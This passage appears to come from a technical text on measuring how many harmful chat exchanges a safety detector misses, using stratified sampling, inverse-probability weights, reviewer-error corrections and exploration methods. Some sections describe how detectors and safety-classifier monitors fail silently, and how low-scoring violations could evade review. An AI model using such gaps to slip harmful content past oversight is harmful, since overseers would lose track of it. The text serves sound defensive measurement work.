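Assigning labels by estimated violation rate can recreate one-sided feedback inside the measurement. If past reviewers found no violations in a low-scoring group, its estimated rate is zero and it gets no labels. Nobody would then notice if uploaders learned to make violating videos that score low. Liu's remedy is to select 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to the score, so that every group keeps some labels.

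The margin of error can also mislead. The standard formula estimates the uncertainty in each group from the violations found there, so a group with none appears to have no uncertainty. In one of Liu's simulations, with 1,000 samples, the calculated standard error averaged 40% below the true one when the low-risk group showed no violations. The company's margin would be even less accurate. On a typical day it would calculate the margin from the first group alone and report recall of 59% to 77%. If the remainder held 1,000 misses instead of 100, the 1,500 labels from it would still contain none about 22% of the time. The company would then report the same range, although its true recall was 32%. Liu recommends the stratified Wilson interval, which allows for some violations even where reviewers found none. In simulations resembling YouTube's data, the standard formula performed poorly until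 the sample reached about 100,000.

### Inverse-probability weights

When some exchanges are more likely to be chosen than others, the company can't simply apply the share of harmful ones in its sample to all the exchanges. Suppose reviewers find 22 misses in the high-scored group and one in the rest. If the company ignored how it chose the 3,000 exchanges, it would estimate 23/3,000 × 998,000, or about 7,650 misses, and a recall of 7%.

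The correction is to divide each miss by the chance that the company had of selecting it. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952:

estimated misses = Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ.

The sum covers every exchange in the sample. *y*ᵢ is 1 if exchange *i* is harmful and 0 if not, πᵢ is the chance that the sample includes it, and 1/πᵢ is its inverse-probability weight. For the first group, πᵢ is 1,500/20,000, or 7.5%, so the weight is 13.3. For the rest, the weight is 652. The 22 misses from the first group and the one from the rest give an estimate of 945 misses and a recall of 39%. That is still far from the truth because the sample happened to include one of the rare misses from the rest, but over many samples the errors cancel.

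They cancel because a miss with selection chance πᵢ enters the sum in a fraction πᵢ of samples and adds 1/πᵢ each time, for an average of exactly 1. Poor detector scores make the estimate less precise, but however poor they are, they don't bias it. The argument fails if πᵢ is zero for some exchanges, since a miss among them can never enter the sum. The estimate also requires the company to record each exchange's selection chance when it draws the sample, because these chances can be hard to reconstruct after the detector has changed.

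An older formula, published by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz in 1943, covers samples in which the same item can be drawn more than once. With *m* draws, each of which selects item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ,

estimated misses = (1/*m*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ,

and an item drawn twice counts twice. When the sample is a small part of the traffic, repeats are rare and the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

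Both formulas also assume that reviewers finish the sample. Liu points out that a platform trying to remove bad videos quickly may send the highest-scoring ones to reviewers first, so that mostly low-scoring ones are still without a verdict when it calculates the estimate. Harmful items may also take longer to confirm, in which case leaving out unfinished reviews makes the estimate too low.

### Recall on six Reddit forums

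The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read this as precision and recall. In their example, a keyword filter run on 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of them toxic, was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. In the version published in 2024, they note that under the draft templates for these reports, platforms would still report only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate".

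The researchers used the same comments to test whether stratified sampling would reduce the labelling enough to make reporting recall practical. They had a language model score the comments that the filter had passed, then sorted these by score into eight groups of equal size. They labelled 50 comments from each group as a pilot and used the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the groups. Estimating the rate of toxic comments to within 20% took about 940 labels, compared with 2,247 for a simple random sample.

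They then tried the method on Reddit comments from December 2022 in six forums. They scored up to 100,000 visible comments in each forum with a model trained to recognise personal attacks, and had 400 labelled, 50 from each of eight groups. The last two columns of the table show how many labels each method would need for a margin of 20%.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Labels, random | Labels, stratified |
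|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and counted every one as a personal attack. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one removal in ten there was for an attack, recall would be 34%. The figures also combine removals by automatic filters and human moderators, while the law concerns only the automatic filters.

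The published margins of error are too narrow. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of 400 comments is six attacks, and the paper's 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75% corresponds to five to seven, but another sample of 400 could easily contain three or ten. The paper's own sample-size calculations imply intervals about 3.5 times as wide, which would put the recall limit between about 76% and 93% for r/legaladvice and between about 8% and 13% for r/politics. The limit would still be much higher for r/legaladvice than for r/politics, but the order of the forums in between is less certain.

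The savings from stratifying ranged from 15% to 42%, even though the scoring model was trained on a different forum. But attacks made up at least 1.5% of visible comments in every forum, almost 40 times the company's miss rate. When Wei and colleagues simulated rarer toxic comments, adding more groups did not help, because each group then had too few pilot labels to show where the toxic comments were.

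### A daily estimate at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for more than a year. This share differs from recall, but both depend on the cases that detectors miss. A platform could calculate recall by combining the share with a count of the cases its detectors caught, measured in the same units.

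Instead of dividing content into groups, Pinterest gives each item its own sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The score comes from the models used to enforce the rules. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores affect selection, and ε is a small positive number that ensures items with very low scores can still be selected. A new item without a score is given a substitute, such as the day's median, so that it can be selected too. A language model labels the sample using a written policy, and the system then divides estimated violating views by estimated total views, using a version of the Hansen–Hurwitz formula.

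Pinterest collects between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for each policy. Over a year in production, using the scores increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's violation rate from one week to the next. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the violations are or how much its language model's errors matter.

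Sampling that favors high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. The parameter γ controls how strongly the sampling favors high scores. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased violations from 0.5% to 1.9% of the sample and made the margin of error 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the margin was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A few low-scoring items had inverse-probability weights so large that they dominated the estimate, and the 10,000 labels carried about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. A team that chose γ by the number of violations found would therefore have picked γ = 4, the least precise of the three settings.

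When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the margin widened by up to 63%. If a detector gets worse, the decline therefore still shows in the estimates, though they are less precise.

That protection comes from labelling fresh samples, and it weakens if a team relies on scores alone. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper Pinterest method for comparing versions of the product. It uses labelled samples to estimate the share of target content at each score level, then applies those shares to the scores of the content each group of users saw. In about 300 audits, its 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. In one experiment, Pinterest removed items whose scores exceeded a cut-off. The estimated drop in target content was 19%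 in one category and 24% in another by direct labelling, but 27% and 36% by the cheaper method. Chance may explain part of the gap. But a filter that removes high-scoring items will lower the scores even where it reduces the target content by less, so a company should be wary of using this method to judge its own detector.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations for the company so far assume that its reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they recognise every harmful exchange but wrongly label one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful. Among the 997,600 harmless exchanges that the detector passed, that would produce 998 false misses. Added to the 400 real misses, these would lower the estimated recall from 60% to 30%. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same proportion of false misses.

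Overlooking harmful exchanges distorts the estimate less than wrongly flagging harmless ones. If reviewers overlooked 10% of harmful exchanges, an estimate of 400 misses would fall to 360. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller who recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will overstate the violation rate by 90%.

If a team knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct for them with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

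true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and *f* the share of harmless items they condemn. The company's measured rate would be 0.14%, and with *f* at 0.1% and *r* at 100%, the formula recovers the 400 misses. But if the company believed *f* was 0.12%, it would calculate 200 misses, and if it believed *f* was 0.08%, 600. Measuring *f* precisely enough to rule out both would take about 96,000 exchanges already known to be harmless.

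The same problem arose in a 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 (1.5%) were positive. The test had given two false positives among 401 known negative samples (0.5%), but with so few errors, the true false-positive rate could exceed 1.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimated that between 0.09% and 3.51% of people had antibodies. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the data alone could not rule out zero, although zero could be ruled out on common-sense grounds.

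Reviewer error also makes it harder to show that a detector meets its target, since reviewers would wrongly mark about 45 harmless exchanges as harmful in a sample of 45,000. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, about a disease caused by tapeworm larvae, gives a formula for how many positive tests to allow before concluding that a disease is not below its target. For the company's 90% recall target at 95% confidence, the formula allows 37 exchanges marked harmful. A detector with no misses would pass this test only about 13% of the time, because reviewers' mistakes alone would usually exceed the limit.

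The easiest fix is for a second person to read everything that the first reviewer marks as harmful. In a sample of 3,000, this is only four or five exchanges a day. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, the 998 false misses would shrink to about one. They won't be fully independent, since both reviewers may misread the same dark joke, but the second reading should still remove careless errors. Dobi and colleagues found that, compared with a single reviewer, a majority vote of three lowered the false-alarm rate by 1.9 percentage points on one set of test items and 1.3 on another. A single reviewer must therefore have marked at least 1.9% of the harmless items in the first set as harmful. That is 19 times the rate assumed for the company, though test sets often contain unusually difficult cases.

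### Comparing two detectors' catches

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate a total without sampling the passed exchanges at all. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. If two sources record *N*₁ and *N*₂ cases, and *N*₁₂ cases appear in both, then

estimated total = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

The formula worked well in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022). For 2000 to 2003, Norway's labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths from injuries at work and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both. Together they listed 214 deaths, and the formula estimates a total of 246. Two other registers, kept for compensation and insurance claims, contained 32 further deaths, bringing the count to 246. The match is partly luck, since pairing the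 inspectorate with the compensation register gives an estimate of 265, and some deaths may have been missing from all four registers.

Suppose the company runs a second detector on the same day's traffic. It catches 500 harmful exchanges, 400 of which the first detector also caught. The formula gives a total of 600 × 500 / 400, or 750 harmful exchanges, which implies a recall of 80% for the first detector. But the true total is 1,000, so the true recall is 60%.

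The formula treats the second detector's 500 catches as a fair sample of all harmful exchanges. The first detector caught 400 of those 500, so the formula assumes that it caught 80% of the total. But the same exchanges are easy for both detectors to catch, and the same ones are hard. If their catches had been independent, they would have had 300 in common, and the formula would have given the correct total of 1,000. In fact, both detectors missed 300 harmful exchanges, while the formula implies that they missed only 50.

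*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for a sound estimate: a clearly defined population, reliable matching of cases between sources, independent sources, and an equal chance for every case to appear in a given source. Two detectors trained on similar data will probably fail the last two conditions. The Norwegian registers came closer to meeting them, since employers reported deaths to the inspectorate while the mortality register relied on death certificates.

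Epidemiologists have the same problem when one doctor supplies several sources. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the hospital staff who code a diagnosis often also report it elsewhere, which makes the estimated total too low. It recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can test whether they depend on each other. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* also used a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which gives a lower limit for the total and is less sensitive to dependence. But no matter how many detectors the company adds, their overlaps cannot reveal a kind of exchange that all of them miss, while a random sample can still include one.

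The second detector found 100 harmful exchanges that the first had missed. Added to the 600 that the first had caught, this makes at least 700 that day, so the first detector's recall cannot be higher than 600/700, or 86%.

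## Labelling a random share of what the detector passed

By labelling a random sample of the exchanges its detector passed, the company can estimate how many harmful ones the detector misses. Adding these labels to the training data can also correct the detector. Without them, a detector can repeat an early mistake for years, however often the company retrains it.

### How a category drops out of review

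Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the detector works by category. It flags every exchange in a category whose estimated harm rate is at least 20%, and passes every exchange in the others. One category is phone scripts, which includes the bail script. It has 100 exchanges a day, 30 of them harmful, so the detector ought to flag it. The company starts with ten labelled exchanges from this category. On average three of them would be harmful, but the chance that at most one is harmful is

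0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 15%.

The estimate is then 0% or 10%, and the detector passes the whole category. Reviewers read only flagged exchanges, so they add no new labels that could correct the estimate. Retraining every night would produce the same estimate, and the company would miss nearly 11,000 harmful phone scripts a year.

A category can still drop out of review after a better start. If two of the ten labels are harmful, the estimate is exactly 20%, and one more harmless label lowers it to 2/11, or 18%. If the company recalculates after every label, the category has a 42% chance of eventually dropping out. An overestimate corrects itself. If a category with a true rate of 10% starts with three harmful labels out of ten, the detector flags it, reviewers read it, and their labels bring the estimate down.

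Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a broad family of models can fail in this way. In their setting, a learner receives a stream of items, each described by a list of numbers *x*. An item's expected label is μ(*x*·β\*), where β\* is an unknown list of weights and μ is a known increasing function. Linear and logistic regression both have this form. The learner should accept items whose expected label is at least a cut-off *c*, and it receives labels only for the items it accepts. For the company, accepting an item means flagging it for review. The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the item's expected label and *c*. A "greedy" learner fits its weights to all the labels it has received and accepts each item whose predicted label is above *c*.

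The theorem makes four assumptions:

- One kind of item, *v*, makes up a tenth of the stream and has no features in common with the rest (its list of numbers is orthogonal to all the others).
- The noise in the labels follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and does not depend on the item.
- The learner starts with *n* randomly drawn labelled items that between them cover every feature, and *n*′ of these are of kind *v*.
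- The true value of *v* is above the cut-off by a small amount τ, which is no more than 1/√*n*′.

Under these assumptions, the greedy learner's expected total loss after *T* rounds is at least a constant times (*T* − *n*)τ. This loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

The proof works like the phone-script example. Since *v* shares no features with other items, the learner's prediction for *v* is the average of its *n*′ labels for *v*. The standard error of that average is 1/√*n*′, and the true value is at most one standard error above the cut-off, so the average falls below the cut-off at least 16% of the time. When it does, the learner rejects *v*, receives no more labels for it, and can learn nothing about it from other items. In the phone-script category, the true rate is only 10 percentage points above the cut-off, which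 is less than the starting estimate's standard error of 14.5 points.

The theorem therefore applies to borderline kinds of item. If 90% of the exchanges in a category were harmful, the chance of getting at most one harmful label in the first ten would be about 1 in 100 million. The theorem also depends on *v* being isolated. In a modern detector, most kinds of exchange share features with others, so labels on flagged fraud emails might also raise the scores of fraudulent phone scripts.

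Shared features can also make a detector worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an example that does not depend on bad luck. In a detector's terms, every item is harmful, and 90% of the stream is one kind of item and 10% is another. The model has one adjustable number, which cannot go below zero. Raising it raises the rare kind's score and lowers the common kind's. With labels for everything, the best setting is zero, which scores both kinds alike. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, only the rare kind reaches the threshold, so all the labels are for harmful items of that kind. Retraining on them raises the number to its maximum, which gives the common kind the lowest score the model can produce. Collecting more labels only from items that reach the threshold would not change this.

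Replacing the model doesn't help either if the new one learns from the old one's labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) summarises earlier work showing that policies learned from the labels of a fixed-threshold policy may fall short of the best one, but that a later team can learn the best policy if the existing one explores at random.

### When the counts follow the reviewers

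*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a different loop, which goes wrong even from a fair start. The paper covers software such as PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities used to decide where to patrol. The software predicts crime from recorded incidents, and officers add the incidents they discover on patrol to the records.

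The model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of red and black balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the balls present at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime ends up with all the patrols. For example, if the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area should get 52% of the patrols but eventually gets all of them.

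This happens because the records count discovered crimes, and officers discover more crime in the places they visit more often. The chat company would create the same loop if it divided its reviewers' hours between fraud and drug questions according to how many harmful exchanges they had found in each category the month before.

Police also learn of crimes from residents' calls, which do not depend on where the patrols go, so Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the model. One test compared the Oakland neighbourhood that had the most recorded drug incidents (609) to a randomly chosen neighbourhood that had seven. Estimated drug use was far closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first neighbourhood should have received 61% of the patrols. It received all of them when the model used only discovered incidents. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula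 gives the first neighbourhood about 66%. Outside reports therefore weaken the loop but do not remove it. This result also assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at its true rate, which the company could not assume about complaints from its users.

Police can correct for this by discarding some of the incidents they discover. If 90% of patrols go to one area, they ignore 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. On average, this has the same effect as dividing each count by how often officers visit, which is the idea behind inverse-probability weights. In simulations, the corrected urn model settled at the true shares. The researchers also filtered PredPol's input this way without changing the program, and its predictions then fluctuated noisily around the right values. The correction still requires some patrols in every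 area, because an area without any produces no records to reweight.

### Choosing what else to read

The simplest remedy is to review a fixed random share of passed exchanges. If the company reads 2%, it reviews two exchanges a day in the phone-script category. If one of the ten starting labels was harmful, the estimate climbs back to 20% after about 13 more labels on average, and the detector flags the category again within about a week. The detector may later stop flagging it, but the random reviews continue, and in the long run the estimate settles near 30%. But across all passed traffic, 2% is 19,960 exchanges a day, ten times the present review queue, and they contain eight misses on average.

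Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced apple tasting, let the random share shrink over time. Their method takes a learning program designed to receive every label and randomly changes some of its "pass" decisions to "flag". Raman and colleagues restate the guarantee. If the original program, told the right answer after every item, would make at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses, the converted program makes on average at most

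*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes over *T* items.

A simplified version with a constant share *p* explains the second term. Reading a share *p* of passed items leads to at most *pT* needless reviews. Reviewers also see only a share *p* of the misses, so the program makes about *M*₋/*p* misses before they have seen the *M*₋ it needs to learn from. The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

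If the program needs to find four misses, the best share to label is 2% for a stream of 10,000 items, with up to 200 needless reviews and 200 misses. For a stream of 1,000,000 items, it is 0.2%, with up to 2,000 of each. The limit on mistakes rises only tenfold when the stream is 100 times as long.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose exactly one phrase in an endless list is harmful. A program that learns the answer after every item needs only one mistake to find the phrase. Raman and colleagues prove that if the program learns the answer only when it flags an item, the number of mistakes must grow with √*T*, where *T* is the number of items. They also show that for some sets of rules, every program's average error stays above some fixed level. If the labels contain errors, a program can still make only about √*T* more mistakes than the best available rule.

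Reducing the share of passed exchanges that reviewers read over time is suitable when the problem stays the same. If attackers find a new method when the company is reading 0.2% of passed exchanges, about 500 harmful exchanges will pass for each one that a reviewer reads, compared with 50 at 2%. A company with persistent attackers should set a minimum share.

Reviewers can also read a larger share of the passed exchanges that scored close to the threshold. *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* describes a document filter that forwards everything it predicts to be relevant, along with documents that fall slightly short, and adjusts the width of that band as it learns. If 300 of the company's 400 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scored passed exchanges, reviewers could read 5% of those and 0.2% of the other 978,000. They would label 2,956 exchanges a day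 and find about 15 misses, nearly twice as many as with the uniform 2%, while reading about a seventh as many exchanges. But they would find one of the other 100 misses, which the detector passed confidently, only about every five days.

Those confident misses may be numerous. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes to predict when three existing safety classifiers were wrong. Probes given a classifier's internal activations caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items it had passed. Probes given only its score caught 9 to 49 percentage points fewer in every comparison. The researchers explain that the classifiers gave the missed items confident "safe" verdicts, whose scores carry little signal. A team with access to its detector's activations could use such a probe to choose passed items for review. But the probe must be trained on labelled passed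 items, and Sandoval and Topcu got their labels by having a language model judge their test collections.

They also tried waiting for an alarm before collecting labels. Their monitor tracked the probes' estimates and triggered a labelled audit when more verdicts than usual looked doubtful. In tests that mixed one new category of harm into recorded traffic, it raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up about 11.5% of the stream. In a separate trial of 100 such episodes, retraining the probes on audited items restored performance in 79, with a median of 600 labels per episode. When the researchers introduced several categories in succession, two of five sequences ended when a new category, fraud in one and material harm in the other, set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, and so no labels to show whether the new material was doing harm. A team that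 uses alarms therefore still needs to label a small random sample when there is no alarm.

### Reading where the detector is unsure

Jiang and colleagues propose reviewing an item if it might plausibly be above the cut-off, even when the best estimate is below. Their algorithm accepts an item when

μ(*x*·β) + ρ√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*) > *c*,

where β is the current estimate of the weights and *A* is a matrix that summarises the features of the items labelled so far. The square root is large for items unlike those the learner has seen, and ρ sets how much benefit of the doubt they get.

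If categories share no features, the square root is 1/√*n* for a category with *n* labels. With ρ = 0.5 and one harmful label out of ten, the phone-script category scores 10% plus 16%, or 26%, and reviewers keep reading it. With no harmful labels out of ten, it scores 16% and drops out, but the algorithm slowly raises ρ over time, so the category eventually returns. The rule uses few labels on clear cases. A category with an estimated harm rate of 1% drops out after about seven labels, while one at 15% stays under review for about 100.

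Jiang and colleagues' algorithm also has a better guarantee than a learner that labels everything for a while, then freezes its model. The algorithm needs about four times as many rounds to halve its average loss, while their guarantee for the frozen model requires about eight times as many.

They tested the algorithm on ten public datasets, including incomes, bank marketing and credit risk. They compared it with greedy retraining and five simple forms of exploration, using linear and logistic regression and two cut-offs for each dataset. The algorithm had the lowest loss in 33 of the 40 comparisons they report in the main paper. The table gives some of the linear-regression results for the cut-off that half the items fall below.

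| Dataset | Greedy retraining | Shrinking random share | Shrinking bonus, same for all items | Bonus by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | 239.5 | 211.7 | 162.3 | 144.9 |
| Bank marketing | 164.2 | 117.9 | 86.3 | 74.6 |
| Customer churn | 47.0 | 30.7 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| Eye state from brain signals | 256.5 | 175.8 | 96.9 | 119.7 |

Giving every item the same bonus amounts to lowering the threshold at first and raising it gradually. On the first three datasets, this achieved more than 80% of the full algorithm's improvement, and on the fourth it did better. A team that cannot calculate uncertainty for a large neural network could therefore start with a lower threshold.

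These experiments favoured exploration more than a safety detector's traffic would. Either half or 30% of the items were above the cut-off, whereas one in 2,500 of the company's passed exchanges is harmful. The researchers also chose each exploring method's best setting in hindsight, which a working team could not do. With logistic regression, the gains were sometimes negligible. On the bank data at the lower cut-off, for example, all seven methods had losses between 23.2 and 23.3.

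Large platforms use this idea. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta combines the outputs of several models into one score for sending posts to human reviewers. It encourages exploration with upper confidence bounds, which are the same kind of bonus for uncertainty.

### When retraining on flags is enough

*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* raised an early objection to this approach. In its experiments, the apple-tasting conversion collected more labels than it needed to perform well. Some ordinary learners, retrained only on the labels they happened to receive, performed significantly better with fewer labels.

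The learners that did well were margin-based, meaning that they adjust until each labelled example is clearly on the right side of the boundary. The perceptron learns only from known mistakes. In the company's case these would all be false alarms, so every correction would lower scores, and the detector would flag fewer and fewer exchanges. A margin-based learner also adjusts when it correctly flags a harmful exchange by a narrow margin. This raises the scores of similar exchanges, including some just below the threshold, so reviewers see those too and the detector explores a little, although no one planned it.

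Simple retraining can therefore suffice when the missed cases resemble flagged ones and the detector flags enough borderline items for its boundary to keep moving. It also helps if the first training set covered every important kind of harm, or if misses are discovered some other way, as when spam reaches the inbox. But the company cannot confirm from its flagged exchanges that the misses resemble them. It could retrain on flags alone and use a modest random sample of the exchanges the detector passed to check whether the misses form a separate group. If reviewers kept finding phone scripts among the misses, the company would know that training on flagged fraud emails had not enabled the detector to catch them.

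### Weighting the labels in training

Once the company has random labels, it must decide how much each should count. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat explains how Stripe handled this for card fraud. Stripe trained a model, set it to block payments that scored above 50, and trained a new one a year later with the same method. The new model did much worse in testing. Its training data lacked the payments that the old model had blocked. Manapat wrote in an earlier conference abstract that a new model trained this way leans towards the fraud that the old one failed to stop.

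Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures for a million payments.

| | Payments | Known outcomes | Known frauds | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each payment let through stands for 20 that the model would have blocked, so it gets a weight of 20. The estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, it would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%. The 5,000 outcomes also reveal the model's false alarms, since 1,000 of those payments were legitimate. Stripe's problem is the reverse of the company's, because cardholders' disputes already reveal Stripe's misses.

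The weights enter training through the loss, which becomes

Σ *w*ᵢ × lossᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is item *i*'s inverse-probability weight. An item with a weight of 20 has the same effect on the gradient as 20 identical items would. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use the same correction when a learner chooses which items people should label. It removes the bias that the choice introduces, provided that the learner keeps the variance under control.

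For the company, flagged exchanges would have a weight of 1 and the random 2% a weight of 50. Each day's eight misses would count as 400, alongside the 600 flagged harmful exchanges. Without weights, misses would be about 1% of the harmful examples instead of 40%, and training would change the detector little.

The weights also multiply labelling mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, the daily random sample will contain about 20 false misses along with the eight real ones, each with a weight of 50. The company would then be training its detector mainly to flag harmless exchanges. The second reading of apparent misses should therefore come before retraining.

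Stripe later tied the chance of letting a payment through to the score. It let more through just above the threshold, where the model was least certain, and perhaps one in 10,000 at a score of 100. This wasted less money on obvious fraud but gave a few payments very large weights. Stripe's precision and recall figures, tracked over a rolling 90 days, jumped whenever one of those payments entered or left the period. The company running the detector would have a similar problem if it read 0.2% of confidently passed exchanges. Each miss found there would have a weight of 500, nearly as much as all 600 of the day's flagged harmful exchanges together. The company could pool labels from several weeks before retraining, or raise the minimum chance of review.

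Manapat adds that the calculation assumes independent events, but a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten more times. The solution is to allow or block all attempts in a payment session together. The company should likewise sample whole conversations, or all of a user's recent conversations, since someone who wants a phone script may ask for it in several ways. Because it has recorded each item's chance of selection, it can also use the same labels to test any number of new detectors and thresholds.

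### Catching cases and estimating the total

Tax authorities face the same trade-off with audits, which recover money from people who underpaid but also show how much tax goes unpaid overall. The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps these purposes separate. It chooses most audits by predicted risk, and also examines a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. It uses the random audits to estimate unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that estimate as $441 billion. The IRS also trains its risk model on the random audits rather than the risk-based ones, which avoids the loop the company creates by retraining only on flags.

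Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true result for every return. They then simulated years of audits in which a method chose some returns, received only those results, and was retrained.

Greedy selection, which audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, recovered money surprisingly well, but its estimates of total unpaid tax were substantially biased. Choosing even a small share of audits at random greatly reduced the bias. The estimates could still be biased, because the method calculated the total from a model's predictions for all returns instead of weighting the audited returns.

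The researchers' own method gives that guarantee. It can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, then repeatedly picks a group at random, favouring the riskier ones, and picks a return at random within it. Since every return's chance of selection is known, the researchers can estimate the total with inverse-probability weights. One setting controls how strongly the method favours risky groups, and raising it recovers more money but makes the estimate less precise. The method recovered about as much as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more.

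A bonus for uncertainty worked less well here than in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The model's errors were larger for people with high incomes, so the bonus led to more audits of them, without recovering more money. More labels will fix uncertainty that comes from having seen too few examples, but uncertainty can also come from cases that are inherently hard to predict, and more labels won't fix that. With such a bonus, the company's reviewers might be sent ambiguous fiction for years for this second reason.

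The study suggests that greedy review could work well for a team at the company that mainly wants to catch harmful exchanges today, and the team would see little reason to change from its daily results. But its estimate of what it missed would be less reliable. A team that must report recall to a regulator or decide whether a detector is safe to keep needs to know each exchange's chance of being selected for labelling, and should accept finding somewhat fewer harmful exchanges per label.

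### What exploration costs

The most visible drawback of labelling is the reviewers' time it takes. The uniform 2% sample would take 33 hours of reading a day at 600 exchanges an hour, the pace of the person who labelled Reddit comments in an earlier example. Reviewers would read about 2,500 exchanges for each miss they found, or about 195 if the sample were weighted towards exchanges near the threshold. In the flagged queue, they read just over three for each harmful exchange.

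Nearly all the extra conversations that reviewers read would be private and harmless. The uniform sample would show them 19,952 harmless conversations a day, compared with 1,400 in the flagged queue. Some would be about illness, debt or a failing marriage, and the users would have done nothing to attract attention. Critics of the IRS similarly say that random audits burden people who paid correctly. Henderson and colleagues found that methods better at recovering money also audited fewer people whose returns needed no change, which is a reason to keep the random sample no larger than necessary. The company could remove names before review, limit which staff have access, and tell its users that people may read a small random sample. If its contracts or the law forbid people from reading the sample, it may have to use a language model as the reviewer. It would then need to measure the model's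 mistakes on conversations that people are allowed to read.

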